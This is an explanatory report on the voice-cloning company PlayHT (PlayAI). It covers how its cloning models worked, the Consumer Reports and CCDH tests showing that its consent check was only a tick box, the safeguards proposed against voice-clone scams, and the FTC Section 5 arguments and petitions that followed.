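# PlayHT (PlayAI): voice cloning, consent checks and the sale to Meta

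## The company and how its voice products worked

PlayHT was a start-up that sold text-to-speech software, which reads written text aloud, and voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. It renamed itself PlayAI in 2024. In March 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports found that PlayAI's users could clone someone's voice after merely declaring that they had the right to. Meta bought the company that July.

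### From a browser extension to its own speech models

Hammad Syed and Mahmoud Felfel, a former WhatsApp engineer, began in 2016 with a free Chrome extension that read articles on the blogging site Medium aloud, according to TechCrunch's *PlayAI clones voices on command* (2024). The extension relied on other companies' speech software. Commenting on McKinnis's *Play (for Medium)*, the post that presented the extension on the software-launch site Product Hunt, one reader said that machine speech was not that great yet. Felfel agreed that human speech was still much better and said the pair had tried many services to find voices that were not so "robotic".

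Syed's later launches on Product Hunt included a web player for articles and a plugin that added narration to WordPress sites. According to PlayHT's *About us*, the founders saw a bigger opportunity in late 2017 and began selling audio tools to businesses and individuals. At that stage PlayHT was largely a reseller that offered synthetic voices from several providers on one platform. It had no outside investors and counted a little over 1,500 customers. The original extension was last updated in September 2020, according to its Chrome Web Store listing, and reviewers complained that year that it no longer worked.

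PlayHT released its own speech model in 2022. Syed presented it as Peregrine, and it appears to be the model that the company's later posts call PlayHT1.0. PlayHT wrote that adding a new speaker to a text-to-speech system had until then usually taken at least 30 minutes of clean studio recordings with phonetic annotations. The company said its model could clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio, with no transcript.

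To show off the model, PlayHT published a synthetic podcast in which the American podcaster Joe Rogan appears to interview the Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who died in 2011. Felton (2022) reported on it on 13 October in *Joe Rogan Interviews Steve Jobs*. A language model that PlayHT had fine-tuned on Jobs's biography and interviews wrote the script for the 19-minute episode, according to *All Synthetic, All the Time*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. PlayHT created the voices from recordings of both men that it found online, according to The Decoder's *You can now listen to a podcast featuring Joe Rogan*. None of this coverage mentions permission from Rogan or Jobs's family.

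The result was uneven. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Joe Rogan Chats Up Steve Jobs Over His Use of LSD* compared some passages to old clips stapled together like a ransom note, but found the imitation of Rogan's tenor and manner surprisingly good. Syed told Gizmodo that the Jobs voice came from "just a few minutes" of speech, much of it noisy, and blamed the noise for the glitches. PlayHT also demonstrated clones of Kevin Hart, Tom Hanks and John F. Kennedy.

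The start-up investor Y Combinator took PlayHT into its winter 2023 batch, a batch that Chris P. reviewed in *AI's Reality or LLM's Hallucination*. Around the same time, *Voice Clones Go Viral*, from DeepLearning.AI, listed PlayHT among several companies that had recently launched free voice cloning from short samples.

This history explains most of the published founding dates. The extension dates from 2016 and the business from late 2017. *PlayHT Analysis*, by the company directory Extruct AI, gives 2022, the year of the first speech model, and 2023 is the year of the Y Combinator batch. The 2024 date matches the change of name. According to Innolope, a directory of start-ups, "Play AI" first appeared on 29 April 2024, as a platform for voice agents. The American Bazaar gives 2019, but the company's own accounts mention no event from that year. The company may have been incorporated then,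 but that is a guess.

In November 2024 PlayAI, which had 40 employees, announced $21 million in seed funding led by Kindred Ventures and 500 Global. It said its models had served almost 40,000 customers. The company's blog post, *We've raised $21 Million to craft the voice of intelligence*, describes the same sum as "seed and pre-seed" money, so part of it may have arrived earlier. The American Bazaar, citing the Crunchbase database, puts the company's total funding at $23.5 million.

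### How a voice clone works

PlayHT gave its fullest technical description when it introduced PlayHT2.0, the successor to its first model. A user supplies a recording, and the system derives from it some representation of the speaker's voice, which PlayHT described only as "some clues about a specific speaker". Typecast, which offers a comparable service, says more specifically in *Instant cloning* that its server extracts a "speaker embedding", a list of numbers that captures the character of a voice, so that similar voices get similar numbers.

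The user then types new text. A language model, similar in principle to those behind chatbots, takes the text and the clues about the speaker and predicts how the matching audio should sound. It outputs a string of "MEL tokens", a compact code for sound. The tokens are named after the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does. A second model, the decoder, fills in the detail that the code leaves out. A third, the vocoder, turns the result into a sound wave.

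The system uses the original recording only to learn how the person speaks, so the words in it hardly matter. A clip of someone discussing the weather can be used to make that voice read out a bank transfer. With PlayHT 2.0 Turbo, a faster version, PlayHT offered a "voice guidance" control that adjusted how strongly the sample shaped the output. Low values gave a more generic voice, and high values exaggerated the voice's distinctive features.

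A few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice because the model has done nearly all of its learning beforehand. Training on a very large number of speakers has taught it how pitch, accent, rhythm and timbre vary and which traits tend to occur together. The sample only has to show where the new voice falls within that variation, and the model fills in the rest using patterns it learned from similar speakers. PlayHT's experience fits this explanation. The company admitted that its first model was poor at "zero-shot" cloning, meaning the imitation of a voice absent from the training data, and blamed the architecture, a small dataset and too little variety among the speakers. For PlayHT2.0, it made the model ten times larger and raised the training data to more than a million hours of speech. It then claimed that the new model could clone a voice from three seconds of audio with no further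 training.

PlayHT demonstrated voice cloning with three seconds of audio, but its website asked for 30 seconds. A reviewer for New York University's School of Professional Studies got a realistic voice from a file of that length. Short samples have since become common. In *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, Microsoft AI recommends samples of 5 to 60 seconds, also without retraining.

A longer recording can give the model examples of how a person expresses different emotions. Half a minute of calm speech contains no shouting, laughter or grief, so the model has to produce them without examples from that speaker. Lance Ulanoff, editor at large of the technology site TechRadar, encountered this limit when he cloned his voice from a short sample. He called the voices "eerily accurate", according to TechRadar's *What is PlayAI* (2025), but his clone sounded the same whether it was talking about dinner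 or a terrible car crash.

A longer recording also makes it possible to train a model on one voice. The rival company ElevenLabs does this for its more expensive clones, and its *What is the difference between Instant Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?* says the training usually takes three to six hours. PlayHT sold a "high-fidelity" clone made from about 20 minutes of samples, but did not explain how it made one. PlayHT's *Clones with voice and accent resemblance* hints at a separate process: customers could create these clones only in the web studio, the clones worked with the interfaces for the older PlayHT 1.0 voices, and they could not stream speech in real time.

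The company disclosed even less about its training data. Syed told TechCrunch that PlayAI used "mostly open datasets" along with licensed data and in-house recordings, totaling "millions of hours of real-life human speech". He said it did not train on customers' data. He would not identify the sources, apparently for competitive reasons. Published figures for the amount of data are hard to reconcile. SiliconANGLE's *AI voice startup PlayAI raises $21M to power a new generation* (2024) gives thousands of hours, while PlayAI's own announcement that month gave "hundreds of millions of conversations" for its newest model. Without the names of the datasets, outsiders cannot tell whose voices the models were trained on or whether those people had agreed to it.

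### The products

Customers used the models through a web studio or an API. In the studio, people making voice-overs, podcasts or training videos could pick a stock voice or a clone, type a script, and adjust pitch, pace and pronunciation. The API let developers' own programs send text and receive audio.

Users could make instant clones in the studio or through the API. In the studio, a user uploaded a file or recorded a sample in the browser, according to PlayHT's *Create a voice that sounds just like you*. Through the API, a developer sent an audio file, from two seconds to an hour long, and a name for the new voice. PlayHT's *Create instant voice clone (via file upload)* lists only these two fields and the account credentials as required. The server returned an identifier, and any later request containing it and some text produced speech in the cloned voice.

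The company put much of its engineering into speed because it wanted its voices to be usable in telephone conversations. The usual measure is the delay between sending the text and hearing the first sound. The company reported delays of less than 800 milliseconds for PlayHT2.0 and less than 300 for Turbo. Turbo could also accept text from a chatbot word by word and begin speaking before the chatbot had finished its sentence.

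Play 3.0 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, followed in October 2024. PlayHT's *Introducing Play 3.0 mini* claimed an average delay of 143 milliseconds, but Fla's *Introducing Play 3.0 Mini* (2024), a notice on the software directory AlternativeTo, gave 189, and PlayHT's *Models* listed 190. The model covered more than 30 languages, and the announcement named nine of them as ready for commercial use. PlayAI had also trained it specially on strings of letters and digits, because speech models sometimes drop or invent words and booking lines need to read flight numbers correctly.

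The company also claimed that Play 3.0 mini made the most faithful clones on the market. It used an open-source model to score how similar each clone was to the original voice, and reported beating its competitors "by a wide margin". The announcement omits the scores and the model's name, so the claim is hard to check.

PlayAI built PlayDialog for conversation. The company released a test version in November 2024 and made the model available to all customers on 3 February 2025. Older systems treated each sentence in isolation, so they could read a reply to bad news in a cheerful tone. PlayDialog used the earlier turns of a conversation to set tone, pace and emotion. Felfel called the mechanism an "adaptive speech contextualizer" in VentureBeat's *Groq and PlayAI just made voice AI sound way more human*, but did not describe its design. A developer could submit a script for two characters,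 assign a voice to each, and get the whole exchange back as one recording. PlayDialog took about 350 milliseconds to produce the first sound, longer than Play 3.0 mini.

PlayDialog has had some outside testing. Podonos, a firm that runs listening tests, had 100 people compare 60 PlayDialog samples with the same texts spoken by ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2.0, and they preferred PlayDialog 76% of the time. Listeners preferred it to a faster ElevenLabs model by ten to one. PlayAI (2025), which called Podonos a partner, published the results and the raw data. ElevenLabs responded by pointing to its longer record with film studios, game companies and publishers, and to the many languages that PlayAI still labelled experimental. The tests did not measure how closely a clone resembled the person, which is what matters for impersonation.

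PlayAI built two further products on these models, PlayNote and a set of voice agents. PlayNote, new in November 2024, turned documents, videos, photographs and songs into podcasts, debates or children's stories, much like Google's NotebookLM. It wrote a script from the uploaded file and voiced it. TechCrunch's reporter uploaded a picture of a chicken mole dish and got a five-minute podcast. The reporter judged PlayNote's clips roughly as good as NotebookLM's. The voice agents, which dated from April 2024, answered customers' calls, scheduled appointments and followed up on sales leads.

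In early 2025 PlayAI also began to offer PlayDialog, by then called "Dialog", through Groq, a company that designs chips for running AI models and rents out access to them. The two sellers reported different speeds. Groq's *Build Fast with Text-to-Speech AI* reports up to 140 characters a second on Groq's chips, against 80 on ordinary graphics processors, while PlayAI put the Groq figure at 215. The service cost $50 per million characters and launched in English and Arabic, which both founders grew up speaking. Groq retired the model in December 2025, according to SignalWire's *Six new text-to-speech engines*.

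### Prices

TechRadar recorded these studio plans in March 2025:

| Price per month | Characters per month | Instant clones | High-fidelity clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | 250,000 | 10 | none listed |
| $99 | 1 million | 50 | 1 |
| $330 | unlimited | unlimited | 3 |

A free plan did not allow commercial use, and the first month of the $39 plan was half price. Some months earlier, Syed had argued to TechCrunch that most scammers would not pay for the high-fidelity clones, which cost $99 a month, or $49 with annual billing. His argument did not cover the instant clones, ten of which came with the cheapest paid plan. According to NYU SPS, PlayHT had earlier offered one clone for free and five for $5.40 a month.

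## What Consumer Reports found when it tested six services

When Consumer Reports tested PlayHT, its researchers could open an account with only a name and an email address, tick a box, and clone a colleague's voice for free. The prices that Syed saw as a deterrent to scammers therefore did not apply.

Consumer Reports published the study on 10 March 2025, using the company's old name, PlayHT. The announcement of the study, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, lists the other five companies as Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of the six, including PlayHT, failed to take "basic steps" against unauthorised cloning.

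### How the researchers tested the services

Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wrote the report. Two months later, the organisation's director of technology policy told a US Senate subcommittee that the researchers had picked services that were free or cheap and that differed in how they guarded against misuse (Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). This sample is useful for comparing kinds of safeguard. Because it was not random, it does not show how common each kind was, and "four out of six" is not a rate for the industry.

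In the main test, the researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each service, using audio that was already public. An impostor would probably start from similar material, such as a video on social media.

The researchers also noted the obstacles that users faced. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the full report, lists these as the personal details needed for an account, the price, and any technical measure for verifying the speaker's consent. The researchers also read each company's privacy policy, and in November 2024 they sent the companies questions about data use, security and preventing unauthorised clones.

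The privacy review covered whether companies trained their models on customers' voice data, shared it with outsiders, or deleted it on request. Some companies reserved the right to train on the data or share it. Some described practices that were more protective than their written policies, but a company can drop an unwritten practice without telling anyone. A more important gap for impersonation is that the customer behind a non-consensual clone is the person who uploaded the recording, so the speaker may have no account from which to ask for deletion.

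### The results by service

| Service | Needed to open an account | Cost of a clone | Consent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Name, email address or both | Free | Self-attestation | Voice cloned |
| Speechify | Name, email address or both | Free | Self-attestation | Voice cloned |
| Lovo | Name, email address or both | Free | Self-attestation | Voice cloned |
| ElevenLabs | More than these, probably payment details | $5 | Self-attestation | Voice cloned |
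| Resemble AI | More than these, probably payment details | $1 | Live-recording check | Researchers got past the check, but the clone was poor |
| Descript | Name, email address or both | Free | Consent statement | Researchers judged that users could get past the check |

The prices come from an NBC News story that NBC Miami carried. The entries on payment details are an inference. Brookman named the four companies that wanted only a name or an email address, and the other two were the ones that charged. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* (2025) dismissed the $5 fee as not much of a barrier. The price is indeed a small barrier, but a card payment leaves a trail to a person, which a throwaway email address does not. The payment still doesn't show the company whose voice is in the recording.

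Accounts of the study differ on what the tick box said. Brookman described a box that users ticked to confirm that they had the legal right to clone the voice, "or make a similar ...", whereas NBC News described it as a statement that the speaker had given authorisation. These claims differ because someone could sincerely believe that the law allows him to imitate a politician or a dead actor without having asked anybody.

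The other discrepancy is over what Resemble AI required. Brookman testified that users had to speak a specific phrase, as they did with Descript. NBC News and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) both describe a requirement to record the audio in real time. Resemble AI may have required both. The table follows the two news accounts because they explain more about what the researchers did.

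### One recording, three checks

Suppose a woman has posted a two-minute video of herself talking about her garden. Without her knowledge, an acquaintance downloads the audio to clone her voice.

A man who wanted to clone a woman's voice without her consent could upload a recording of her to PlayHT, declare that he had the right to use it, and get the clone. PlayHT would have received the same information if she had uploaded the recording herself and ticked the same box, so it could not tell the two cases apart. A developer using PlayHT's API may not have made even that declaration for each clone, since it was not among the required fields. The developer could have made it earlier, when accepting the terms of service.

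Resemble AI would not have accepted the file for a first clone. The acquaintance would have had to record audio on the spot. A fresh recording lets the company infer that the speaker is probably present, but it doesn't establish consent, because a person can talk into a laptop without knowing what the recording is for. If Brookman is right that Resemble AI also required a set phrase, the company would have had somewhat better evidence of consent, depending on the phrase.

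The garden video fails at Descript for a different reason: the woman never speaks the consent statement in it. The acquaintance would normally have to ask her to read the statement aloud, and she would then learn of the plan and could refuse. Of the three checks, only this one is aimed at consent itself. If the voice in the statement is also the voice that Descript clones, the company has a recording of that voice agreeing. It has no proof of who the speaker is, because nobody has matched the voice to a name or an identity document.

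The researchers also got past Resemble AI's check, one of the two stronger ones, though according to IT Brew they did not find the resulting impersonation "compelling". They judged that users could get past the other, Descript's, as well.

An earlier test gives some idea of how much a consent statement slows a determined user. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six services produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians for *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). It tested five statements per politician, or 40 per service, and counted a test as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

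PlayHT and Speechify had no technical barrier, and each produced convincing clips in all 40 tests. Three other services required a recording of a specific statement, and the researchers worked around all three. Descript still produced 34 convincing clips, the video tool Invideo AI 38 and the video editor Veed 27. In the remaining tests, the services produced unconvincing audio rather than refusing. Working around the requirement took effort and reduced quality somewhat. It may explain why about a third of Veed's clips were unconvincing, though Veed's cloning may simply have been worse. The tests did not measure how many casual users give up when a service demands a statement they do not have. Deterring those users may be the main benefit of such a check, which would fit the Consumer Reports view, quoted by Biometric Update, that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

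### Four services or five

Consumer Reports found that four of the six services lacked meaningful safeguards, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) repeated that figure. NBC News, reporting on the same tests, said that five of the six had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no technical means of confirming consent. It did not group Resemble AI with them because Resemble AI had a check, even though the researchers got past it. NBC News counted the services without an effective safeguard, so it included Resemble AI with the other four. It called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective", but IT Brew reported that users could easily bypass that one too, which would bring the count to six.

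The count of four is more useful for judging what a company tried to do, and the count of five for judging what a victim could rely on. PlayHT is in both counts and would be left out only under a standard that accepted a user's word as a safeguard.

### The Harris clone and Syed's reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found PlayHT's check inadequate before Consumer Reports did. Its May 2024 test covered eight politicians, including Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and it listed a PlayHT clip of her among its examples. The group also compared the six services' published rules, looking for explicit bans on non-consensual cloning, misleading content and content meant to influence elections. PlayHT was the only service with none of these bans. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Michigan Public, 2024), an NPR report on the test, came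 to the same conclusion about PlayHT's policies. The company did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

The result of 40 out of 40 amounts to eight voices cloned out of eight, because five sentences in one politician's voice are not five separate tests of whether a service will clone that politician. The failure rate is still 100%.

Six months later, a TechCrunch reporter covering PlayAI's funding round cloned Harris's voice again. Music Business Worldwide's *PlayAI snags $21m in funding to launch AI voice-cloning platform* recounts that the reporter only had to certify having the rights. PlayAI still had not blocked her voice, which ElevenLabs was already blocking in May.

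Syed replied that PlayAI had "several ethical safeguards in place" and mentioned two. He said the company could identify whether its technology had produced a given piece of audio, and that when someone reported misuse, it would "promptly verify the origin of the content" and act against it. He did not explain in that reply how the identification worked or how often it was wrong.

Both measures take effect after someone has made the clone. A check before cloning applies to every user and requires nothing from the victim. Removal afterwards begins only when the victim or someone else discovers the audio, and that person needs a copy of it and some reason to suspect PlayAI rather than a competitor.

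These conditions are easy enough to meet for a fake Harris speech spreading on social media, because the clip is public, many people are listening, and her staff have every reason to complain. They are harder to meet when a scammer calls a grandparent in a grandson's cloned voice and asks for bail money. A grandparent who has sent the money has probably never heard of PlayAI. The call is also over in minutes and often leaves no recording for even a perfect detector to examine.

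PlayAI also knew too little about its users to enforce its rules well. Opening an account required only a name and an email address, so someone whose account was closed could open another. TechCrunch also reported that PlayAI's community portal had hosted explicit content. If so, the company had been slow to deal with material on its own site, which it could have found without a detector.

### What the companies answered

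Claburn reported in The Register that several of the companies defended their practices in reply to the November 2024 questions. Others did not reply.

ElevenLabs gave the most detailed answer on record. Biometric Update reports that the company was adding cryptographically signed metadata to its audio, following an industry standard for recording a media file's origin. The company also listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA", and a system called No-Go Voice that blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. It is unclear what the CAPTCHA covered, but the researchers were still able to clone their colleague's voice after ticking a box.

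ElevenLabs' blocking of public figures worked, but only for those on its list. In the May 2024 test, it refused all 25 requests for the five American and British politicians. It accepted the requests for the three from the European Union, and 14 of those 15 clips were convincing. Consumer Reports used an ordinary employee's voice, so its test bypassed what was probably ElevenLabs' best safeguard. But scammers also need ordinary people's voices to call their relatives.

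Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. The researchers had already got past them.

There is no public record of a reply from PlayHT. Claburn does not name the companies that defended themselves, so PlayHT may have been one of them. PlayHT, Descript, ElevenLabs, Speechify and Lovo did not immediately respond to The Register. The closest thing to a defence is what Syed told TechCrunch in the month Consumer Reports sent its questions, but he was responding to a reporter's test, not the study.

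Gedye did find one relevant statement by PlayHT, a blog post that listed "pranks" among the uses for its voice tools. Speechify likewise suggested prank phone calls. A prank call in somebody else's voice works only if it fools the listener, and the person imitated often does not know about it. It is hard to see how a company could recommend this and also expect users to take the tick box seriously.

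### What the test could not measure

The employee whose voice the researchers used presumably agreed to it. If so, the researchers may have been telling the truth when they ticked the box, and the clone was not strictly non-consensual. This hardly matters for PlayHT, because a company that does not verify declarations accepts false ones as well as true ones. The two tests with politicians' voices also cover cloning without consent, since nobody suggests that Harris agreed to either clone.

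One voice is too few to judge the quality of each service's clones. The researchers also tested during a single period, and companies can change their sign-up pages quickly. Speechify, another of the six services, still faced criticism in July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint accusing it of failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. When a company kept silent, the researchers had to rely on its website and privacy policy, so they could have missed internal safeguards such as reviews of suspicious accounts.

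The largest gap in the evidence is how people used what these services made possible. Consumers reported nearly 854,000 impostor scams to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion, according to Gradient Flow. Claburn notes that only about a fifth of the reports involved a loss, and that the share involving cloned voices was unknown but presumably small. NBC News found little research on the question.

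Surveys do not establish how common voice-cloning scams are. IT Brew cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of 7,000 respondents said they had experienced one or knew someone who had. Several respondents may have been thinking of the same victim, and most people cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was a clone. Scammers posed as grandchildren in trouble before this software existed, and a bad line and the listener's fear do much to make the impersonation convincing.

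The hundreds of accounts that Consumer Reports collected from the public in early 2024 also cannot show whether anyone used PlayHT to make the calls to relatives. One man from Massachusetts, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, fell for a caller who sounded very much like his nephew. The caller may have used a voice clone, or may just have been a good mimic who knew the family. Brookman could name ElevenLabs as the tool used for the robocall that imitated Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary, but he could not name the tool for the calls to relatives.

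Gedye also acknowledged that anyone with some technical skill can run open-source cloning software without passing a consent check. She still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. How much fraud that would prevent depends on how many scammers would switch to open-source software, and nobody has measured that.

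## Proposed safeguards and what was done about them

Consumer Reports asked PlayHT and its competitors to add safeguards at several points, from the opening of an account to the moment somebody hears the audio. It did not ask them to stop selling voice clones. Brookman listed the safeguards in his Senate testimony of May 2025. They would stop quite different kinds of misuse, and some of the easiest to add would do little to protect a grandparent who gets a call from a cloned voice.

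### Before the clone exists

Consumer Reports wanted companies to confirm the speaker's consent, for example by requiring a recording of a unique script. If the service writes a new script for each request, no existing recording can contain it. This would prevent the workaround the researchers used at Resemble AI. NBC Miami reported that they passed the company's live-recording check by playing an audio file from a computer.

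The check works only if software compares the spoken words with the script, and the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. Even then, an impostor could forge the statement with a clone from another service. For example, he could have cloned a voice at PlayHT by ticking a box, used the clone to generate Descript's consent statement, and played the recording to Descript. Anyone who can do this already has a clone of the victim, so he gains at most a better one. A speaker may also read the script under pressure, or without understanding what it is for.

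Reading a consent script would take most honest users about a minute. But a family may want to recreate the voice of someone who has died or lost the ability to speak, and who therefore cannot read the script. A company would have to handle such requests by hand.

Consumer Reports also asked companies to collect credit card details, names and email addresses, so that investigators could trace fraudulent audio to a user. This would mainly deter people with a reputation to lose, such as the Maryland school athletic director who, Brookman said, reportedly cloned his principal's voice to fake a racist rant. It would not stop anyone willing to pay and be identified, and would do little to stop a professional with a stolen card. Honest users without a card would lose access, and the company would hold more personal data about everyone else. Collecting this data is also in tension with another of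 the study's recommendations, listed by Gradient Flow, that companies keep data collection to a minimum.

To block cloning of public figures, a service can compare each voice sample with a stored list when a user submits it, and refuse any match. This could stop fake celebrity endorsements and election robocalls, but it could also block satirists and people whose natural voices resemble a public figure's. The check does not protect private individuals or public figures missing from the list, as happened with European politicians at ElevenLabs.

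The most demanding proposal was for staff to supervise cloning, and Consumer Reports asked companies only to "consider" it. Staff could ask who the speaker was and what the voice was for. Those questions would probably catch most casual misuse, though a forged letter of permission might fool the staff. Customers would wait longer and pay more. PlayHT could hardly have kept offering free instant clones, since even a few minutes of an employee's time costs more than a free user brings in.

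### After the clone exists

Filters for scam phrases, which Consumer Reports called "semantic guardrails", check text when the user submits it. They can also block scams that don't use a cloned voice. Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs that scammers use generic AI voices to pose as staff of government agencies, banks and utilities (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). A consent check can't stop these scams because the scammer hasn't copied anyone's voice.

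Scam scripts are hard to filter because they resemble ordinary speech. A real grandson might well say he has had an accident and needs money. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also hinder novelists and banks making training videos about fraud. A scammer can reword a script until it passes. Some tools convert live speech into another voice, so there is no text to filter unless the service transcribes the speech first.

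With watermarking, the company hides a signal in the finished audio and offers a tool that detects it later. This has almost no effect on honest users. A watermark can help a social network label a viral clip, or help investigators identify which company to ask for the customer's details, but it does not stop a phone call made with a cloned voice. Each company's tool recognises only its own audio, so a negative result does not rule out other services as the source. Brookman conceded that bad actors would try to strip out hidden identifiers or move to services that add none. He still favoured them, and noted that California had passed a law in September 2024 requiring generative AI products to embed such identifiers and offer detection tools.

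The consent statement looks like the most useful safeguard on the list against family-emergency scam calls. It acts before any harm is done, protects people who are not famous, and does not depend on the victim keeping a recording.

### Cloning software that anyone can download

One objection is that rules for commercial services burden honest customers while criminals go elsewhere. Someone who runs a freely downloadable cloning model on his own computer doesn't have to go through a consent statement or a payment form, and he can switch off any watermark. Hassan's letter gives this objection some support. She quoted researchers at the security firm NCC Group, who found in September 2025 that the tools for real-time voice cloning were "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means".

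Gedye replied that American companies should still make misuse harder. Brookman's Senate testimony suggests this would matter, because in the vast majority of the cases he described, scammers had used commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap, and had not built their own. A political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs for the fake Biden robocall.

Such cases may overstate the share of commercial tools, because investigators can identify a company's product more easily than a model running on somebody's laptop. But they show that some people take the convenient option. The reply is fairly convincing for an amateur who wants one clone, but much weaker for an organised gang, which can set up the software once and use it for thousands of calls. It will also weaken as downloadable software gets easier to install.

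### The agreement with Reality Defender

An outside firm's detection tools do not depend on the scammer's software adding a watermark. In April 2025 PlayAI partnered with Reality Defender, which sells tools for detecting synthetic media. Reality Defender's chief executive, Colman, wrote in *Reality Defender Partners with PlayAI to Combat Voice Deepfakes* that the firm would use PlayAI's "existing and future" voice models to improve its detectors. He did not mention the previous month's Consumer Reports study, and the timing alone is not evidence that the study led to the deal. Reality Defender also had a partnership with ElevenLabs to expand its voice training data, according to Biometric Update.

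Detectors of this kind generally learn from labelled examples of real and synthetic speech. Speech models leave slight regularities in the sound that vary by model, so a detector trained on older systems may miss speech from a new one. With PlayAI's models, Reality Defender could generate many clips of known origin, degrade them to resemble phone calls, and retrain its detector on them. Early access to a future model would let it do this before scammers had the model. This should help most with detecting audio from PlayAI and is less certain to help with audio from other sources.

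Even a good detector raises many false alarms when clones are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 calls to a bank used a cloned voice, and the detector caught nine of them but also flagged 1% of the genuine calls, about 100 of the roughly 109 alarms would be false. A bank can ask flagged callers for another proof of identity. Colman named call centres, government agencies and large companies as the clients who would benefit, but did not include people who get calls at home.

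A detector also cannot establish whether the speaker consented, because the audio contains no evidence of it. If an actor licensed his voice for an audiobook and a scammer cloned a teenager's voice for a call asking for bail money, both using PlayAI, a perfect detector would flag both recordings as synthetic.

### The case under Section 5

Consumer Reports concluded from the study that products with minimal safeguards "may run afoul of existing consumer protection laws". The main one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

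The closest precedent Brookman cited was Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques for any bank account number without reasonable safeguards to ensure they controlled the account. Although fraudsters wrote the bad cheques, the Commission successfully sued Qchex for failing to prevent a foreseeable misuse. PlayHT likewise took its users' word that they had the right to use a voice that might be somebody else's. Brookman also cited nearly a hundred data-security cases since 2005 in which the Commission held companies responsible for failing to anticipate how attackers would use their systems.

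The analogy is limited because a forged cheque draws directly on the victim's account, while a cloned voice does no financial harm until somebody believes it. Brookman also drew on the Commission's 2024 case against Rytr, whose software could produce unlimited fake reviews, but the Commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

The easiest thing for the Commission to prove against PlayHT would have been that the injury was hard to avoid. Neither a woman whose voice is cloned from an online video nor the relative who gets the scam call has any dealings with the company. Substantial injury would have been harder to prove, because nobody has publicly traced a family-emergency scam to PlayHT. But a substantial likelihood of injury can be enough, according to Brookman's account of the data-security cases.

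The main dispute would probably have been over whether the harms outweighed the benefits. Brookman said there were "limited positive use cases" for the voice tools his organisation had assessed, which is hard to reconcile with his listing audio editing, film dubbing and narration as legitimate uses. But his argument does not depend on that claim, because the Commission would have to compare cloning with a proper consent check to cloning without one, and reading out a sentence is little trouble for most people who clone their own voice. Descript already required a consent statement for a free clone, so PlayHT would have struggled to argue that a check was too expensive. Brookman stressed that he was not proposing strict liability, under which a company would be liable for every misuse whatever precautions it took.

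Winning such a case might not produce much money. The Commission cannot impose penalties for most violations of Section 5, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it often cannot recover what consumers lost. The agency had 1,221 staff when Brookman testified, down from 1,746 in 1979. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, so Consumer Reports appealed to them as well. It also suggested new legislation to ban cloning services that lack basic safeguards.

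Congress was also considering the NO FAKES Act, which would prohibit digital replicas of people made without their permission. Brookman thought it could work with amendments, but objected that it largely exempted the developers of cloning tools and overrode many state laws. In that form, it might have done little about a company like PlayHT.

### The petition and the stalled rule

Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) called for investigations of voice-cloning companies, enough FTC staff to carry them out, and a finished rule against impersonating individuals. More than 75,000 people had signed when Consumer Reports delivered the petition, which Biometric Update covered in August 2025.

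The Commission had proposed the rule in 2024 to extend a ban on impersonating governments and businesses to cover impersonating individuals. Consumer Reports (2024) filed a comment on it that May. Under the petition's proposal, the rule would also hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". A company that makes no checks could claim it didn't know about any fraud, so the Section 5 argument might apply more widely than a rule with that wording.

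By the time the petition was delivered, Consumer Reports was asking the Commission to "recommence" work on the rule, which implies that the work had stopped. The rule is probably still unfinished, because the Consumer Federation of America relied on Section 5 and state laws in a complaint about voice cloning that it sent to the Commission in July 2026. It would probably have cited a rule on impersonating individuals if one had been completed.

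### The complaint about Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, prepared its *Draft Complaint* (2026) about Speechify with students at UCLA's law school and also addressed it to state attorneys general. Consumer Reports had cloned a voice on Speechify for free. *Draft Complaint* records that cloning had since moved to paid plans, which started at $19 a month and were billed annually.

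Speechify Studio also now showed users a script to read aloud before it cloned a voice. This resembled the consent check Consumer Reports had recommended, but it lacked the comparison between the spoken words and the script that makes such a check work. When the testers played a pre-recorded clip with different words, Speechify accepted it. They could also skip the script by uploading a file. The user then ticked a box and typed a name, which could be any name.

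The federation calls the script a false safeguard and therefore deceptive. Whether it was deceptive depends on what users took it to be. Speechify may have meant it only as convenient text for people who did not know what to say into the microphone, in which case the company promised no verification. The lack of a real check would still matter for the unfairness claim.

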